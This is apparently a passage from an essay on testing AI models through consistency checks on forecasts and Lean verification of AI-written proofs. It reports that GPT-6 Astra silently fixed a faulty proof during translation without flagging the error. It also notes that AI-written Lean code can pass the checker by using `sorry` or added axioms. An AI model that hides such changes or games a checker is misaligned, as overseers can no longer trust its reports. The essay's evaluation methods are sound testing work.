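Consistency separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. This might help testers whose ordinary benchmarks are saturated, but only if the differences in consistency reflect something people care about. Here the consistency and accuracy rankings were close, with a correlation of 0.91. However, some of the newer models may have seen the actual stock prices in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

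In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, the contradictions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions at once. Adding an irrelevant note, even one about the asker's morning coffee, made them worse, and the most harmful notes raised the profit about tenfold. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same effect of asking questions together. In separate chats, three models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios on almost every check. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. When its earlier answers are in the conversation, a model can make the next one consistent with them, whether or not they were accurate. A tester looking for errors should therefore ask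 each question separately, while a user who needs a usable set of probabilities should ask for them together.

### Consistent and still wrong

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are useless, but no bettor can profit from a contradiction between them.

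Developers can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules it used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts didn't reliably improve. In an earlier study, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. Strong violations of the rule on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rule on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

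Removing a contradiction always improves the forecasts taken together, but it can make one of them worse. Suppose the model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, then moves these to 55% and 45%. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.410 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. This gain is tiny, and if the event happens, the forecast that moved from 60% to 55% got worse. The adjusted forecaster returned only its answer to the original question, so that answer wasn't guaranteed to improve. And if the right probability was 5%, both 60% and 55% are badly wrong.

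The checks can still find errors, even if they can't certify answers. If a model denies a suspect bail but grants it when the suspect's record is made worse, a court knows not to rely on the model in that case, even without knowing the right decision. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks that can already expose errors in forecasts on questions that won't resolve until 2028.

A failed check proves an error only if the questions are related as the tester thinks. The opposite of "Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035?" is "Will half or fewer be women?" If a tester writes "fewer than half" instead, an even split fits neither question, and a model whose two probabilities add up to 97% may be right. Models wrote many of the questions in these studies, so the tests need to be checked as carefully as paraphrases.

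### Checking the work instead of the answer

In mathematics, a tester can check the proof itself as well as look for contradictions, because a proof contains everything needed to verify it. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds, regardless of the question's wording or what the model saw in training.

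This makes it possible to check results that people can't. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

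OpenAI's October 2026 papers show the method's strength and its limited reach. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Mathematicians still have to read the arguments in papers without code.

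The kernel checks the formal statement, so a person has to confirm that it matches the intended question. If the baker's problem has 60 rolls sold out of 48, the question is faulty, but Lean will still accept a proof of `6 * 8 - 60 = 0`, because by default it treats these as whole numbers that can't go below zero. The theorem is correct under Lean's definition of subtraction, but it doesn't describe the baker's rolls.

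Specialists can disagree about whether a proof answers the question asked, even when the proof is sound. OpenAI described one of its later results as part of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the official problem description excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI hadn't supplied. A proof checker can't settle his objection because it can't determine whether the proof answers the official problem.

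Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and noted in mid-November that nobody had done this systematically for the October papers. Testers can look for the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and for added axioms that assume what the proof should establish.

A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct form is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model corrected the error without flagging it and produced a valid proof, so checking the Lean code would not have revealed the mistake in the written version.

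They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results can't rely on the code to show that the paper's argument is correct.

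The kernel is software, so it can have faults too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding these faults. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so several independently written checkers can check the same proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that this kernel can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent and the software that runs the kernel works properly.

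A verified proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show how reliably the model finds such proofs, and the model might have failed if the problem had been worded differently. Lean lets testers check this even on problems that nobody has solved. A tester could fix one formal statement, describe the problem to the model in 20 different ways and count how many attempts produce a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. Every success would be certain, so testers could calculate strict accuracy and flip rates without an answer key. The test would take a lot of computing, since OpenAI's October results took about three hours of computing each on average, and it would work only for questions that someone can state formally. For forecasts and bail decisions, testers still have to rely on contradictions.
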